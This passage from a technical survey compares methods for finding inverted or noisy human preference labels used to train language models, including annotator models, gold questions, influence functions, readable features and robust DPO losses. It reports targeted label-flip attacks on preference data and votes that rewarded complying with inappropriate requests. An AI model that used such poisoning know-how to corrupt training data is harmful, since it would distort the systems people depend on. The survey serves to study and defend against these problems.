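An annotator is inverted if the off-diagonal entries for picking B when A is better and A when B is better add up to more than the two diagonal entries for picking the better answer. An annotator who recognizes every tie, but otherwise picks the better answer 40% of the time and the worse one 60%, is inverted and still scores 0.6. Only a score above two thirds rules out inversion.

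For HelpSteer2, Huang and colleagues used each label's position in the list as a stand-in for the annotator. The six positions had scores from 0.479 to 0.699, and grades were more generous in some positions than in others. But if different people's labels share a position, an annotator whose labels are inverted could have them spread over several positions and mixed with everyone else's.

### How much better were the trained models?

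RGPO drops pairs that the model considers tied and gives less weight to pairs that annotators disagree on. Huang and colleagues compared it with majority labels by training models with DPO and two related methods, SimPO and IPO. The table gives results for MultiPref on two tests in which an AI judge compares the trained model's answers with those of an older GPT-4. AlpacaEval 2 win rates are adjusted for answer length.

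| Method and starting model | AlpacaEval 2, majority → RGPO | Arena-Hard, majority → RGPO |
|---|---|---|
| DPO, Llama 3 8B | 35.6% → 38.3% | 43.7% → 46.6% |
| DPO, Qwen 2.5 7B | 50.8% → 52.0% | 78.2% → 77.1% |
| SimPO, Llama 3 8B | 60.5% → 63.3% | 36.1% → 37.6% |
| SimPO, Qwen 2.5 7B | 73.1% → 80.1% | 82.8% → 85.2% |
| IPO, Llama 3 8B | 42.0% → 42.9% | 51.9% → 53.1% |
| IPO, Qwen 2.5 7B | 54.6% → 55.8% | 81.3% → 80.9% |

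Most of the gains are between one and three points, and two of the twelve results got slightly worse. The largest improvement on HelpSteer2 only partly made up for a drop caused by SimPO with majority labels, which had cut Llama's Arena-Hard win rate from 36.9% before training to 6.1%. RGPO raised it to 26.1%.

The estimated labels helped more than the weights. With DPO on Llama, the labels alone raised the AlpacaEval 2 score from 35.6% to 37.5%, while the weights alone raised it to 35.8%.

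But much of the relabeling consisted of marking more pairs as ties. The share of ties in MultiPref rose from 12% to 29%, so RGPO trained on 7,424 pairs instead of 9,177. This 19% drop also explains the 19% reduction in training time that Huang and colleagues report as a benefit. The models may have improved because RGPO removed pairs of similar quality, whether or not it measured annotators' reliability correctly.

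One comparison partly addresses this. Removing the labels that annotators had marked as unsure raised the Arena-Hard score from 43.7% to 45.2%, a gain about half as large as RGPO's, but this filter removed only 4% of labels. A closer test would drop the 1,753 pairs with the most evenly split votes and keep the majority label on the rest.

RGPO's weights would also misuse an inverted annotator's votes. Suppose two annotators with scores of 0.7 choose A, and an inverted one with a score of 0.2 chooses B. In Dawid and Skene's model, the vote for B is further evidence for A. RGPO's weighting step treats it as disagreement and gives the pair a weight of 0.71, compared with 0.88 if all three had chosen A, so the pair with stronger evidence counts for less in training.

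### Answers that appear in only one comparison

The face dataset has about 55 comparisons per image, and the reading dataset has about 50 per passage. In most preference datasets, by contrast, a model writes two answers to a prompt, people compare them, and neither answer appears in another pair. Each pair then has its own two scores, which can't be checked against other pairs.

If each of these pairs has only one label, the competence models can't detect inversion. They start by assuming that every annotator is reliable, and the best fit under that assumption gives the recorded winner the higher score in every pair. Every $d_i$ in BoRaEM's update is then positive, so every annotator gets a positive competence, including one who always chose the worse answer.

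The scores have no unique solution unless a chain of comparisons connects all the items. Chen and colleagues work around this by adding an imaginary item that wins once and loses once against every real item. This keeps the scores finite, but it adds no information about which labels are wrong.

Having several labels per pair does allow a check, but the competence models then lose their advantage over methods that treat pairs separately. The sign of a pair's score gap $d$ indicates which answer is better, and its size indicates how easy the choice is. The expression $\sigma(\gamma_k d)$ is then the same equation as in GLAD, the model that adds item difficulty.

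Having each answer appear in many pairs matters more than having many annotators label each pair. Chen and colleagues simulated 4,000 labels on pairs drawn from 100 objects. With one label on each of 4,000 pairs, Crowd-BT's estimates of annotator quality correlated at 0.96 with the true values, and it ordered 96% of object pairs correctly. With the same number of labels on only 200 pairs, each labeled by 20 annotators, the correlation was 0.97, but the share of correctly ordered pairs fell to 79%.

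Collecting several answers to each prompt provides some of this benefit. Four answers form six pairs, but three score gaps determine all six. If different annotators prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, at least one of those labels must conflict with the scores. Over many prompts, an inverted annotator would be involved in more of these conflicts than other annotators.

A reward model can also connect the pairs. It calculates scores from the text, so a label on one pair can affect the scores of similar answers in other pairs. BoRaEM instead gives each item a separate score. Shejole and colleagues suggest that future versions for RLHF could learn which features of an answer matter while identifying unreliable annotators.

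## What can be detected when each pair has one label or no labeler is named?

Researchers can still find individual wrong labels, and sometimes a whole inverted slice of the data, by comparing each label with something other than a second annotator's label. They can't identify an annotator whose labels are inverted unless someone recorded who gave each label. A model trained on the suspect labels can reveal a minority of labels that contradict the rest. But if most labels of one kind are inverted, the model learns the inversion, and researchers need an outside standard or someone to read the responses the labels favor to find it.

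### Why annotator models fail on most public datasets

Dawid and Skene's model needs several labels per pair from identifiable annotators, which MultiPref provides but HH-RLHF and HelpSteer2 don't.

Having one label per pair defeats the model even when the names are public. Suppose software puts the better answer first half the time. An annotator with accuracy $p$ then picks the first answer with probability

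$$\tfrac12\,p+\tfrac12\,(1-p)=\tfrac12,$$

whatever $p$ is. A perfect annotator, a guesser and an inverted annotator all produce what looks like a series of coin flips, so the labels fit every value of $p$ equally well. The substitutes get more information from the text of the answers or from extra questions to the annotator.

| Method | What it compares the label with | Who can use it |
|---|---|---|
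| Outside reward models or AI judges | The preferences of models trained on other data | Anyone |
| A classifier as an extra annotator | Predictions learned from the same dataset, plus any other labels on the pair | Anyone, if some pairs have several labels from known annotators |
| Gold questions | A known answer | Whoever collects the labels |
| Repeated questions | The same annotator's earlier answer | Whoever collects the labels |
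| Influence functions | A small set of trusted labels | Anyone with such a set |
| Readable features | A person's view of what the labels ought to reward | Anyone |

### Asking models that never saw the labels

*Clean First, Align Later* (2025), a comparison of cleaning methods, includes two detectors that rely on outside models. In one, a language model scores both answers in a pair. The other uses six high-ranking public reward models and marks a label as wrong if more than half of them score the rejected answer higher or, under a stricter rule, if all six do.

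Suppose each of the six reward models is right on 80% of pairs, their mistakes are independent, and 10% of the labels are wrong. The majority rule then catches 90% of the wrong labels, and 86% of the labels it flags are wrong. The unanimous rule catches only 26% of the wrong labels but almost never flags a correct one.

Real models share many errors, so a committee of six is less reliable than this calculation suggests. Its preferences can also be inverted. On a slice of the data where each model prefers the better answer only 30% of the time, the majority rule would flag 74% of the correct labels and 7% of the wrong ones. A committee can still detect inversions that the ten-model ensemble trained on HH-RLHF could not, as long as its members don't make the same systematic error as the annotators.

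*When Data is the Algorithm* (2025) applied a single outside reward model to several datasets used for DPO. The model scored the rejected answer higher in a "non-negligible number" of pairs, including some from UltraFeedback and HelpSteer. GPT-4 supplied the scores in UltraFeedback, so those pairs are disagreements between two AI systems, which don't establish which system is right.

*Auditing Safety Preference Supervision with Recorded Derivations* (2026) replaces the AI judge with a set of written rules. The researchers store attributes of each prompt and answer, apply the rules to them, and record the steps that led to each safety label. A solver checks that two rules with different verdicts can never both apply, and the researchers list every combination of attributes that no rule covers. Anyone who doubts a label can look up the rule behind it, which isn't possible with a reward model's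 score. A bad rule or a wrong attribute will still produce a wrong label.

### A classifier as an extra annotator

Goh, Tkachenko and Mueller (2022), in *CROWDLAB*, combine annotators' labels with the predictions of a classifier, which for preference data would be a reward model. The probability that the first answer is better is a weighted average,

$$\frac{w_M\,m+\sum_j w_j\,v_j}{w_M+\sum_j w_j},$$

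where $m$ is the classifier's probability. The value $v_j$ represents annotator $j$'s vote. If annotators match the majority 75% of the time on average, $v_j$ is 0.75 for a vote for the first answer and 0.25 for a vote for the second.

An annotator's weight depends on how often they agree with others, and equals $2s_j-1$ for an agreement rate of $s_j$ if each position wins half the time. The classifier's weight is calculated the same way from its agreement with majority labels, then multiplied by the square root of the average number of labels per pair.

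Suppose an annotator and the classifier each have an agreement rate of 70%, and the average pair has 1.21 labels. The annotator's weight is 0.4 and the classifier's is 0.44. On a pair with no other labels, the annotator picks answer A, but the classifier gives A only a 10% chance. The combined probability for A is 0.41, so CROWDLAB rates B as more likely to be correct, even though the pair's only label is A. But the agreement rates come from pairs with more than one label, so CROWDLAB can't calculate the weights for a dataset like HH-RLHF, which has no such pairs.

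Goh and colleagues tested CROWDLAB on photographs, using 511 annotators chosen mostly from the least accurate in a larger pool. With the stronger of two classifiers, errors were 13.8 times as common among the 500 labels that CROWDLAB rated least reliable as in a random sample. The figure was 12.8 for the classifier alone and 8.7 for Dawid-Skene, so most of the improvement over Dawid-Skene came from using the images. Preferences are harder to predict than the contents of a photograph, so a reward model would probably help less.

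The classifier can also help find inverted annotators when a dataset names its annotators but has only one label per pair. Each annotator's score is the average probability that the classifier gives to their choices. If the classifier always gives the better answer a 70% probability, an annotator who is right 80% of the time averages 0.62, a guesser 0.50 and an annotator who is right 20% of the time 0.38. CROWDLAB's own formula handles inverted annotators poorly because it gives a negative weight to anyone who agrees with others less than half the time, and the weighted average can then fall below 0 or rise above 1.

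A classifier trained on the suspect labels fails on an inverted slice for the same reason as the ten-model ensemble. Goh and colleagues take each prediction from a copy of the classifier that was not trained on that item. This prevents the copy from memorizing the item's wrong label, but it still learns the inversion from the other labels in the slice.

### How many gold questions does it take?

Gold questions work with one label per pair because the check doesn't involve other annotators. But whoever collects the data has to include them from the start, and nobody can add them to a finished public dataset.

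An inverted annotator with $p=0.3$ and a guesser with $p=0.5$ are hard to tell apart. The table gives the smallest number of questions that keeps the probability of each error, flagging the guesser or missing the inverted annotator, within a stated limit.

| Limit on each error | Gold questions | Flag as inverted if this many or fewer are right |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 39 | 15 |
| 5% | 67 | 26 |
| 1% | 130 | 51 |

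By contrast, ten questions are enough to distinguish $p=0.3$ from $p=0.8$ with both error rates below 5%. A developer who only wants to remove bad annotators therefore needs few questions, but learning which bad annotators' labels still carry information takes dozens.

Liu, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions*, recommend using between a few tens and a hundred gold questions. They argue that these should have clear answers and look like the rest of the work. They select the pairs on which a reward model is most certain, and suggest that experts then review the selection. In most of the six datasets they checked, one reward model agreed with the human label on more than 90% of the tenth of pairs on which it was most certain.

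They also ran an experiment with 90 annotators on Prolific. Some gold questions were ordinary pairs chosen in this way, while others contained an instruction such as "Please select the first option." Annotators who answered every gold question correctly were more accurate on the other pairs than those who missed any, and the difference was larger when the gold questions were ordinary pairs. An annotator can spot an instruction and follow it without reading any other pair carefully.

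A reward model with a blind spot may be certain of the wrong answer, so gold questions chosen by its certainty could penalize annotators who answer correctly. Very clear pairs also won't catch annotators who fall for a confident, well-written mistake. Testing for an inverted slice requires gold questions from that slice with independently verified answers.

Paid annotators may also adjust to the test. Liu, Cai and colleagues model annotators who earn a bonus if they pass and work just hard enough to have a good chance of passing. Because these annotators stay close to the pass mark, extra questions reduce the uncertainty in the result less than they would for someone with a fixed accuracy. With $n$ questions, the variance of the pass-or-fail result shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n\log n}$, so going from 25 questions to 100 reduces it by a factor of only 2.4.

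### Asking the same person twice

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *How Humans Help LLMs*, compare two ways to check annotators when pairs have no agreed answer. One is to have an expert label some of the same pairs. The other is to show the annotator some pairs twice. They assume that an annotator labels a fraction $\eta$ of pairs carefully and guesses on the rest, which gives these agreement rates:

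$$\text{with the expert: }\frac{1+\bar c\,\eta}{2},\qquad \text{with themselves: }\frac{1+(1-\delta)\,\eta}{2}.$$

Here $\bar c$ measures how strongly careful annotators' preferences agree with the expert's, and $\delta/2$ is the chance that a careful annotator changes their answer.

On close calls, $\bar c$ is small. Suppose careful annotators and the expert favor the same answer, and each choose it 70% of the time. Then $\bar c$ is 0.16, and a fully careful annotator agrees with the expert on 58% of pairs, compared with 50% for a guesser. If careful annotators change their answers 5% of the time when they label a pair again, they agree with themselves on 95% of pairs, while a guesser still does so on 50%. Liu, Wang and colleagues calculated that, on three of four real datasets, an expert would have to check between 100 and 500 labels per annotator, even with an ideal test. They consider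 this impractical for an annotator who produces about 1,000 labels a week.

Their model doesn't include inverted annotators, who can be perfectly consistent and so look fully careful.

Repeated questions can nevertheless reduce the number of gold questions needed. Suppose an inverted annotator is wrong on 70% of pairs but gives the same answer to a repeated pair 95% of the time. Eleven repeats are enough to distinguish this annotator from someone who clicks at random, with both error rates below 5%. Ten gold questions then distinguish the inverted annotator from one who is right 80% of the time. The total is 21 extra questions, compared with 67 using gold questions alone. Repeats don't distinguish the inverted annotator from someone who always picks the longer answer and is right half the time, because that person is also consistent.

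### Tracing a reward model's errors to particular labels

Influence functions are a way to estimate how each training example affects a model's mistakes. Min, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Impact of Human Feedback via Influence Functions*, apply them to preference labels. They start with a small set of pairs whose labels they trust and calculate, for each training label $d$,

$$\mathcal I(d)=-\nabla L_{\text{trusted}}^{\top}\,H^{-1}\,\nabla\ell(d).$$

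The first term is the gradient of the loss on the trusted pairs, and the last is the gradient of the loss on label $d$, which gives the direction that label pushes the reward model. The matrix $H$ accounts for how strongly the rest of the data constrains each parameter. The result estimates how much the loss on the trusted pairs would change if label $d$ counted slightly more in training. A positive value means the label makes the reward model worse on those pairs.

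The calculation takes a lot of computing resources because each gradient has 42 million numbers. Min and colleagues compressed each one to about 65,000, which reduced the storage for 100,000 labels from 15.6 terabytes to 24 gigabytes. Compression took 11 hours, but computing the influence scores afterwards took 92 seconds.

To test the method, they reversed some labels in HH-RLHF's helpfulness data. In one experiment, they reversed 6.6% of the labels to favor longer answers and used 2,629 trusted pairs in which the shorter answer had won. In the other, they reversed 4.2% to favor flattery and used 171 pairs in which the less flattering answer had won. The method ranked a reversed label as more suspicious than an unreversed one 80% of the time for length and 71% for flattery. Ranking labels by the reward model's confidence in them did so 62% and 59% of the time.

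They then applied the length test to the original labels. Human reviewers judged 47 of the 100 most suspicious labels wrong, 38 correct and 15 ties. In a random sample of 100, they judged 13 wrong. The method is therefore a good way to choose labels for review, but reversing all the flagged ones would have introduced almost as many errors as it fixed.

Because the trusted labels come from outside the suspect data, influence functions can expose a slice where most labels are wrong. But the trusted set has to contain pairs similar to those in the slice, or the wrong labels will have little measurable effect on it. As few as 50 trusted pairs were enough in the length experiment. When Min and colleagues took the pairs from HelpSteer2 instead of HH-RLHF, the 80% fell to 62%. The choice of pairs also determines what counts as an error. If short answers always win in the trusted set, labels favoring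 long answers look harmful, including some that are correct.

### Turning preferences into readable features

All of these methods require someone to decide in advance what to test or whom to trust. *What's In My Human Feedback?* (Movva, Milli and colleagues, 2025; presented at ICLR 2026) instead starts by describing what the labels reward. Its method, WIMHF, has three steps.

First, an embedding model converts each answer into 1,536 numbers that represent its meaning. The researchers subtract one answer's numbers from the other's and train a sparse autoencoder on the differences. This small network must reconstruct each difference from a few of its 32 features, and about four are active for a typical pair. A feature is positive if the first answer has more of some quality and negative if the second does.

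Second, GPT-5 reads five pairs with high values of a feature and describes what distinguishes the answers, for example "uses emojis." A smaller model then applies that description to 300 other pairs. The researchers keep the description only if its results correlate significantly with the feature's values.

Third, they estimate how each feature $z_j$ relates to the labels, using

$$P(\text{first answer preferred})=\sigma(\alpha+\beta_j z_j+\gamma\ell),$$

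where $\ell$ is the difference in word count. A positive $\beta_j$ means that annotators tend to favor the feature when the answers are equally long.

The first two steps don't use the labels, so inverted labels can't distort the descriptions. They affect only the direction in the third step, where a person can notice that annotators favor something they shouldn't.

WIMHF recovers much of the information in the labels. Averaged across the datasets, its features achieved 67% of a reward model's improvement over chance at predicting preferences. The figure was 93% on Chatbot Arena votes but only 30% on HH-RLHF, so someone reading the features could miss many patterns in HH-RLHF's labels.

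### Arena votes against refusals

The strongest pattern in the Arena votes was a preference against refusals. With length held constant, an answer's predicted win rate was 31 percentage points lower when it refused the request than when the other answer did. The refusal feature was active in 16% of pairs. Voters also disfavored answers that avoided sexual content, by 14 points. HH-RLHF's annotators, by contrast, disfavored answers that went along with violent or illegal requests, also by 14 points.

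Models sometimes refuse harmless requests, so a vote against a refusal isn't necessarily an inverted label. Movva and colleagues therefore read the pairs with the highest values of the feature. In these, one answer usually refused an inappropriate request while the other complied, and voters almost always chose the one that complied. These labels are inverted by a safety standard but may be accurate by the voters' own standard, since the chosen answer did what they asked. Some are also debatable, such as a vote for a fictional interview hinting that a plane-crash survivor had eaten the other passengers.

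### What the 37% safety gain measures

Movva and colleagues reversed the labels on up to 1,000 of these pairs. The pairs came from a dataset based on two releases with about 240,000 votes. They trained one small reward model on the original labels and others on the modified labels, then tested them all on RewardBench 2. With 1,000 labels reversed, accuracy on the safety questions rose from 8.9% to 46.2%, a gain of 37 percentage points that the paper reports as "+37%." Accuracy on the other parts, including mathematics and instruction following, stayed within the margin of error.

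The figure measures how often a reward model gives the best answer the highest score. The researchers didn't train a chatbot using this reward model, so the result doesn't show how much a chatbot's harmful output would fall. Even the improved reward model was wrong on more than half of the safety questions.

The starting accuracy of 8.9% was well below the 25% expected from random guessing, because the reward model had learned from the Arena votes to score unsafe answers higher. Used to look for wrong labels, it would have approved most votes for harmful answers and flagged the votes for refusals. Training ten such models, or holding out each pair in turn, would have given the same result.

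People found the problem by reading the features because they could compare the pattern with their own idea of a good answer. They also have to read the pairs that produced the pattern. In Community Alignment, mentioning environmental sustainability lowered an answer's predicted win rate by 34 points. Movva and colleagues read examples and found that the answers often brought up sustainability where it wasn't relevant. One user had asked for stylish outfits for a formal event, and the rejected answer recommended renting or buying secondhand. The labels were reasonable, though the drop in win rate alone might look like hostility to environmentalism. Reversing them would have taught a model to lecture people about the environment.

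## What do robust training losses do with inverted labels?

Most robust losses help only when labels are wrong at random. A loss that assumes the same flip rate for every pair, below one half, can't change which answer a model learns to prefer on an inverted slice of the data. One such loss, robust DPO, makes the model more confident in the wrong answer on that slice. The same formula corrects an inverted annotator's labels if it uses that annotator's own flip rate. Newer methods estimate a flip rate for each pair or limit how much any single label can affect training, but most of the evidence for them comes from labels that researchers reversed on purpose.

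### Conservative DPO softens every label

For each pair, let $z$ be the implied score of the recorded winner minus that of the recorded loser. DPO's usual loss is $L(w,l)=-\log\sigma(z)$. If someone swapped the winner and the loser, the loss would be $L(l,w)=-\log\sigma(-z)$. Conservative DPO, which Eric Mitchell described in 2023, mixes the two:

$$L_{\text{cons}}=(1-\varepsilon)\,L(w,l)+\varepsilon\,L(l,w).$$

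Conservative DPO assumes that every label has the same chance $\varepsilon$ of being wrong. It uses label smoothing, which means training aims for a probability below 100%. With $\varepsilon=0.1$, the loss on a pair is lowest when the model gives the recorded winner a 90% chance of being better, which corresponds to an implicit reward gap of 2.20 between the two responses. Ordinary DPO has no such limit, so a large network can memorize a wrong label and become ever more confident in it.

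Conservative DPO doesn't undo the effect of wrong labels, though. Suppose one answer is clearly better and 20% of the labels are wrong. Ordinary DPO learns to give the better answer an 80% chance. Conservative DPO with $\varepsilon=0.2$ learns to give it $0.8\times0.8+0.2\times0.2=68\%$, which is further from the correct 100%.

*Provably Robust DPO* (Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan, 2024) shows that conservative DPO approximates a more exact loss, which gives the recorded label a probability of $(1-\varepsilon)\,\sigma(z)+\varepsilon\,\sigma(-z)$. This is the Crowd-BT equation with an annotator quality of $1-\varepsilon$.

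### Robust DPO corrects the average

Chowdhury and colleagues instead propose robust DPO, which subtracts the swapped loss:

$$L_{\text{rob}}=\frac{(1-\varepsilon)\,L(w,l)-\varepsilon\,L(l,w)}{1-2\varepsilon}.$$

To see why this works, let $A$ be the ordinary loss when the label is correct and $B$ the ordinary loss when it is reversed. The recorded label is correct with probability $1-\varepsilon$ and reversed with probability $\varepsilon$, so the average of the robust loss is

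$$\frac{(1-\varepsilon)\big[(1-\varepsilon)A-\varepsilon B\big]+\varepsilon\big[(1-\varepsilon)B-\varepsilon A\big]}{1-2\varepsilon}=\frac{(1-\varepsilon)^2-\varepsilon^2}{1-2\varepsilon}\,A=A.$$

The terms with $B$ cancel. On average, the robust loss on noisy labels equals the ordinary loss on correct ones.

Because $L(l,w) = L(w,l) + z$, conservative DPO lowers the gradient weight of every recorded label by $\varepsilon$, while robust DPO raises it by $\varepsilon/(1-2\varepsilon)$. The table shows the effect when the model already favors the better answer by 3 points and 20% of labels are wrong. Positive numbers are updates towards the better answer, and negative numbers are updates towards the worse one.

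| Loss | Correct label | Inverted label | Average push |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary DPO | 0.05 | −0.95 | −0.15 |
| Conservative DPO | −0.15 | −0.75 | −0.27 |
| Robust DPO | 0.38 | −1.29 | 0.05 |

On average, robust DPO matches the push of 0.05 that ordinary DPO would have if every label were correct. But each inverted label pushes harder under robust DPO than under ordinary DPO, so the method works only if correct labels on the same kind of pair outweigh the inverted ones.

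Chowdhury and colleagues prove a limit on the error in the trained model's parameters. For a simplified model with $d$ parameters, trained on $n$ pairs, the error is at most of order

$$\frac{1}{1-2\varepsilon}\sqrt{\frac{d}{n}}.$$

Robust DPO therefore needs about $1/(1-2\varepsilon)^2$ times as many labels as ordinary DPO would need with correct labels. This is 2.8 times as many at a flip rate of 20% and 25 times at 40%. The proof assumes that flips are random, that $\varepsilon$ is known and below one half, and that the starting model's answers are varied enough. For neural networks in general, the bound doesn't shrink to zero as the data grows.

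In practice, nobody knows $\varepsilon$, so Chowdhury and colleagues suggest choosing it by cross-validation. On HH-RLHF, they tried four values and kept the one with the best accuracy on held-out labels. Held-out labels from the same source contain the same inverted slices, so a model can score higher on this check by learning the inversions.

### When the wrong labels fall on one kind of pair

Suppose every pair has a clearly better answer, and 20% of all labels are wrong. In one dataset, the wrong labels are spread evenly. In another, they all fall on a quarter of the pairs, where 80% of labels are wrong. If a share $q$ of the labels on some kind of pair favors the better answer, robust DPO aims for a corrected preference of

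$$c=\frac{q-\varepsilon}{1-2\varepsilon}=\frac{q-0.2}{0.6}.$$

The table gives the probability that each loss teaches the model to assign to the better answer.

| Loss | Wrong labels spread evenly | The inverted quarter | The other three quarters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary DPO | 0.8 | 0.2 | 1 |
| Conservative DPO | 0.68 | 0.32 | 0.8 |
| Robust DPO | 1 | 0 | 1.33 |

Robust DPO recovers the right answer when errors are evenly spread. On the inverted quarter, it learns the reversed preference more firmly than ordinary DPO does, because its average loss there is the same as ordinary DPO's would be if every label were wrong. On the remaining pairs, the value of 1.33, which is too high to be a probability, means that the loss keeps falling without limit as the gap grows, so the model becomes more and more confident until something else stops it.

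The corrected values for the two parts of the dataset average to 1, which is correct overall, but neither part's value is correct.

A different $\varepsilon$ wouldn't fix this. Rearranging the formula gives

$$c-\tfrac12=\frac{q-\tfrac12}{1-2\varepsilon},$$

so for any $\varepsilon$ below one half, the corrected preference is on the same side of one half as the labels. Conservative DPO doesn't change the side either. It does less harm on the inverted quarter, but only because it weakens every preference, including the correct ones.

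### How robust DPO performed in tests

Chowdhury and colleagues reversed 40% of the labels at random, then trained a small language model to write positive movie reviews. Nishimori, Zhang and colleagues (*On Symmetric Losses for Robust Policy Optimization with Noisy Preferences*, 2025) also reversed labels at random, but in HH-RLHF and UltraFeedback. Xu, Ye and colleagues (*When Human Preferences Flip*, 2025) reversed labels on pairs with certain features, such as particular answer lengths.

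*Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* (Yang, Xu and Lai, 2026) compares random flips with two deliberate attacks on SHP, a dataset of preferences from Reddit. One attack reversed the labels with the greatest potential effect on training, and the other reversed labels that would steer the model towards a particular target. The paper measures how far each trained model is from one trained with DPO on the original labels, so lower is better.

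| Dataset and measure | Labels reversed | DPO | Robust DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Movie reviews, average reward | 40% at random | 0.88 | 0.99 |
| HH-RLHF, win rate | 40% at random | 79.6% | 79.7% |
| UltraFeedback, win rate | 40% at random | 55.5% | 55.2% |
| UltraFeedback, accuracy of an 8B model | 40%, by answer features | 65.0% | 64.0% |
| SHP, distance | 30% at random | 0.041 | 0.010 |
| SHP, distance | 30%, greatest potential effect | 0.155 | 0.304 |
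| SHP, distance | 30%, targeted attack | 0.289 | 1.079 |

Robust DPO's two clear successes both came with random flips. Nishimori and colleagues also tested it with random flips and gave it the true flip rate, but it made no difference. Yang and colleagues gave it the true rate too, and under the two attacks it ended up two to four times as far from the result of clean training as ordinary DPO did. The worked example would predict this when wrong labels are concentrated. Yang and colleagues used a simple model that scored fixed text embeddings, so the size of the effect may differ in a full language model.

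On HH-RLHF with unaltered labels, Chowdhury and colleagues found that robust DPO with $\varepsilon=0.1$ improved a Llama 2 model's win rate by 51%, compared with 46% for DPO and 39% for conservative DPO. But this doesn't show that robust DPO corrected any wrong labels, because it pushes the model harder on every pair, which might help even if all the labels were right.

### Giving each annotator a flip rate

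The robust loss can handle inverted annotators if each annotator has a separate $\varepsilon$. For someone who is wrong 80% of the time, it becomes

$$\frac{0.2\,L(w,l)-0.8\,L(l,w)}{-0.6}=\frac{0.8\,L(l,w)-0.2\,L(w,l)}{0.6}.$$

The right-hand side is the robust loss for the swapped label with a flip rate of 20%. Entering the annotator's true flip rate therefore reverses their labels without a separate relabeling step. You can estimate that rate with gold questions or, if several identifiable annotators label each pair, with a crowdsourcing model such as Dawid and Skene's.

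In the earlier crowd, 80% of annotators are right 80% of the time and the other 20% are right 20% of the time, so the overall flip rate is 32%. If the inverted annotators work on randomly chosen pairs, robust DPO with $\varepsilon=0.32$ still gives the right answer on average, but it needs 7.7 times as many labels as training on correct ones. Using each annotator's own flip rate instead reduces this to 2.8 times as many.

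Using each annotator's own error rate matters more when inverted annotators cluster on one topic. If they supply 70% of the labels on medical questions, 38% of those labels are right. Correcting with the overall error rate of 32% gives the better medical answer a probability of $(0.38-0.32)/0.36=0.17$, which is worse than the uncorrected 0.38. Correcting each annotator's labels with their own rate brings the probability back to 1.

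With a single rate below one half, dividing by $1-2\varepsilon$ doesn't change which model has the lowest loss, so a programmer might leave it out. But when each annotator has a separate rate, the division is needed because it supplies the minus sign that reverses an inverted annotator's labels. Rates close to one half can also cause trouble. At $\varepsilon=0.45$, the two losses get weights of 5.5 and −4.5, so a label that is almost random has a very large influence. It's better to drop such annotators or give them less weight.

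*RE-PO* combines the two approaches by estimating each annotator's reliability, $\eta=1-\varepsilon$, during training. It treats the correctness of each label as unknown and works with DPO and several other preference losses. Suppose the language model gives the recorded winner an 80% chance of being better. By Bayes' rule, the label has a 94% chance of being right if the annotator's reliability is 0.8, but only a 50% chance if it is 0.2.

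Ruling out the fully reversed solution requires outside evidence, as it does with Dawid and Skene's model. Per-annotator flip rates also don't help on an inverted slice where usually reliable annotators make the same mistake. Modeling those errors requires a flip rate that depends on the pair.

### FA-DPO estimates a flip rate for each pair

Xu and colleagues' method, flipping-aware DPO or FA-DPO, calculates a flip rate for each pair from features of its answers:

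$$\varepsilon(x)=\sigma\big(\omega^\top h(x)+\omega_0\big).$$

The features $h(x)$ describe the answers' lengths, their perplexity (how surprising the model finds the text) and the difference between their implied scores. Training adjusts the weights $\omega$ along with the language model. If $p$ is the model's probability that the recorded winner is better, the loss on a pair is

$$-\log\big[(1-\varepsilon)\,p+\varepsilon\,(1-p)\big].$$

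FA-DPO's estimated flip rate can exceed 50%, in which case training favors the answer labeled as the loser. When the model is undecided between the two answers, the gradient's weight is 0.3 for a flip rate of 20%, zero for 50% and −0.3 for 80%. If its estimates are right, FA-DPO can therefore correct a slice of inverted labels, which conservative and robust DPO can't.

Labels alone can't guarantee that FA-DPO estimates the flip rate correctly. In the worked example, 80% of the labels on a quarter of the pairs favor the worse answer. FA-DPO could fit these labels with a flip rate of 80%, or it could treat the worse answers as better and fit a flip rate of 20%. Both explanations give the recorded labels the same probability.

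The paper's two main theorems don't resolve this, because each assumes what the other concludes. One shows that the language model learns the correct preferences if the flip rates are right, and the other shows that the flip rates converge to their true values if the model's preferences are already right.

Xu and colleagues start with a warm-up. Neural networks tend to learn general patterns before they memorize exceptions, so a partly trained model may already rank the better answer higher on pairs with wrong labels. FA-DPO uses this early model to estimate the flip rates, then alternates between updating the rates and updating the model. In one test with 20% of labels reversed, accuracy was 97% to 99% with the warm-up and 77% to 85% without it.

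The simulated errors in this study resemble an inverted slice more than random flips do. Xu and colleagues used a randomly chosen formula to calculate a flip probability from each pair's features, then reversed every label with a probability of at least 0.8. The only correct labels left in that slice were any that had been wrong before the reversal.

They then trained a small model, Pythia-1B, on HH_Golden, a version of HH-RLHF in which the better answer is much easier to recognize. The table gives the model's accuracy on unaltered test pairs.

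| Labels reversed | DPO | Conservative DPO | Robust DPO | FA-DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 98.9% | 99.2% | 96.8% | 99.6% |
| 10% | 93.5% | 93.2% | 96.7% | 99.2% |
| 20% | 83.5% | 82.5% | 87.8% | 98.1% |
| 30% | 73.3% | 73.3% | 73.7% | 99.0% |
| 40% | 58.6% | 60.9% | 56.8% | 98.8% |

DPO's accuracy was close to the share of labels that Xu and colleagues did not reverse, as one would expect if the model learned the reversed preference throughout the slice and the correct preference everywhere else. With 30% and 40% of labels reversed, conservative and robust DPO did little or no better than DPO, while FA-DPO lost hardly any accuracy. When a larger model, Llama 3.1 8B, was trained on UltraFeedback with 40% of labels reversed, its accuracy was 78.9% with FA-DPO and 65.0% with DPO.

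However, this test suited FA-DPO because the formula that chose which labels to flip had the same mathematical form as the one FA-DPO was fitting. FA-DPO could use only the length features, which made the task somewhat harder, but those were among the features that determined the flips.

Real inverted slices may depend on something that none of the features measure directly, such as whether a confident answer is false. If the slice is also easy to recognize, the language model may learn the inverted preference during the warm-up. FA-DPO would then treat the wrong labels as correct.

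FA-DPO helped less on UltraFeedback's unaltered labels. It raised Pythia's accuracy from 68.2% to 73.1%, but the win rate of the model's written answers was 66.9%, compared with 67.0% for DPO.

### Symmetric losses don't need a flip rate

Nishimori and colleagues avoid estimating $\varepsilon$ by choosing a loss $S$ with the property

$$S(z)+S(-z)=K,$$

where $K$ is a constant. One example is the sigmoid loss, $S(z)=1/(1+e^z)$, for which $K=1$. DPO's logistic loss doesn't have this property. If a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the labels is wrong, the average symmetric loss is

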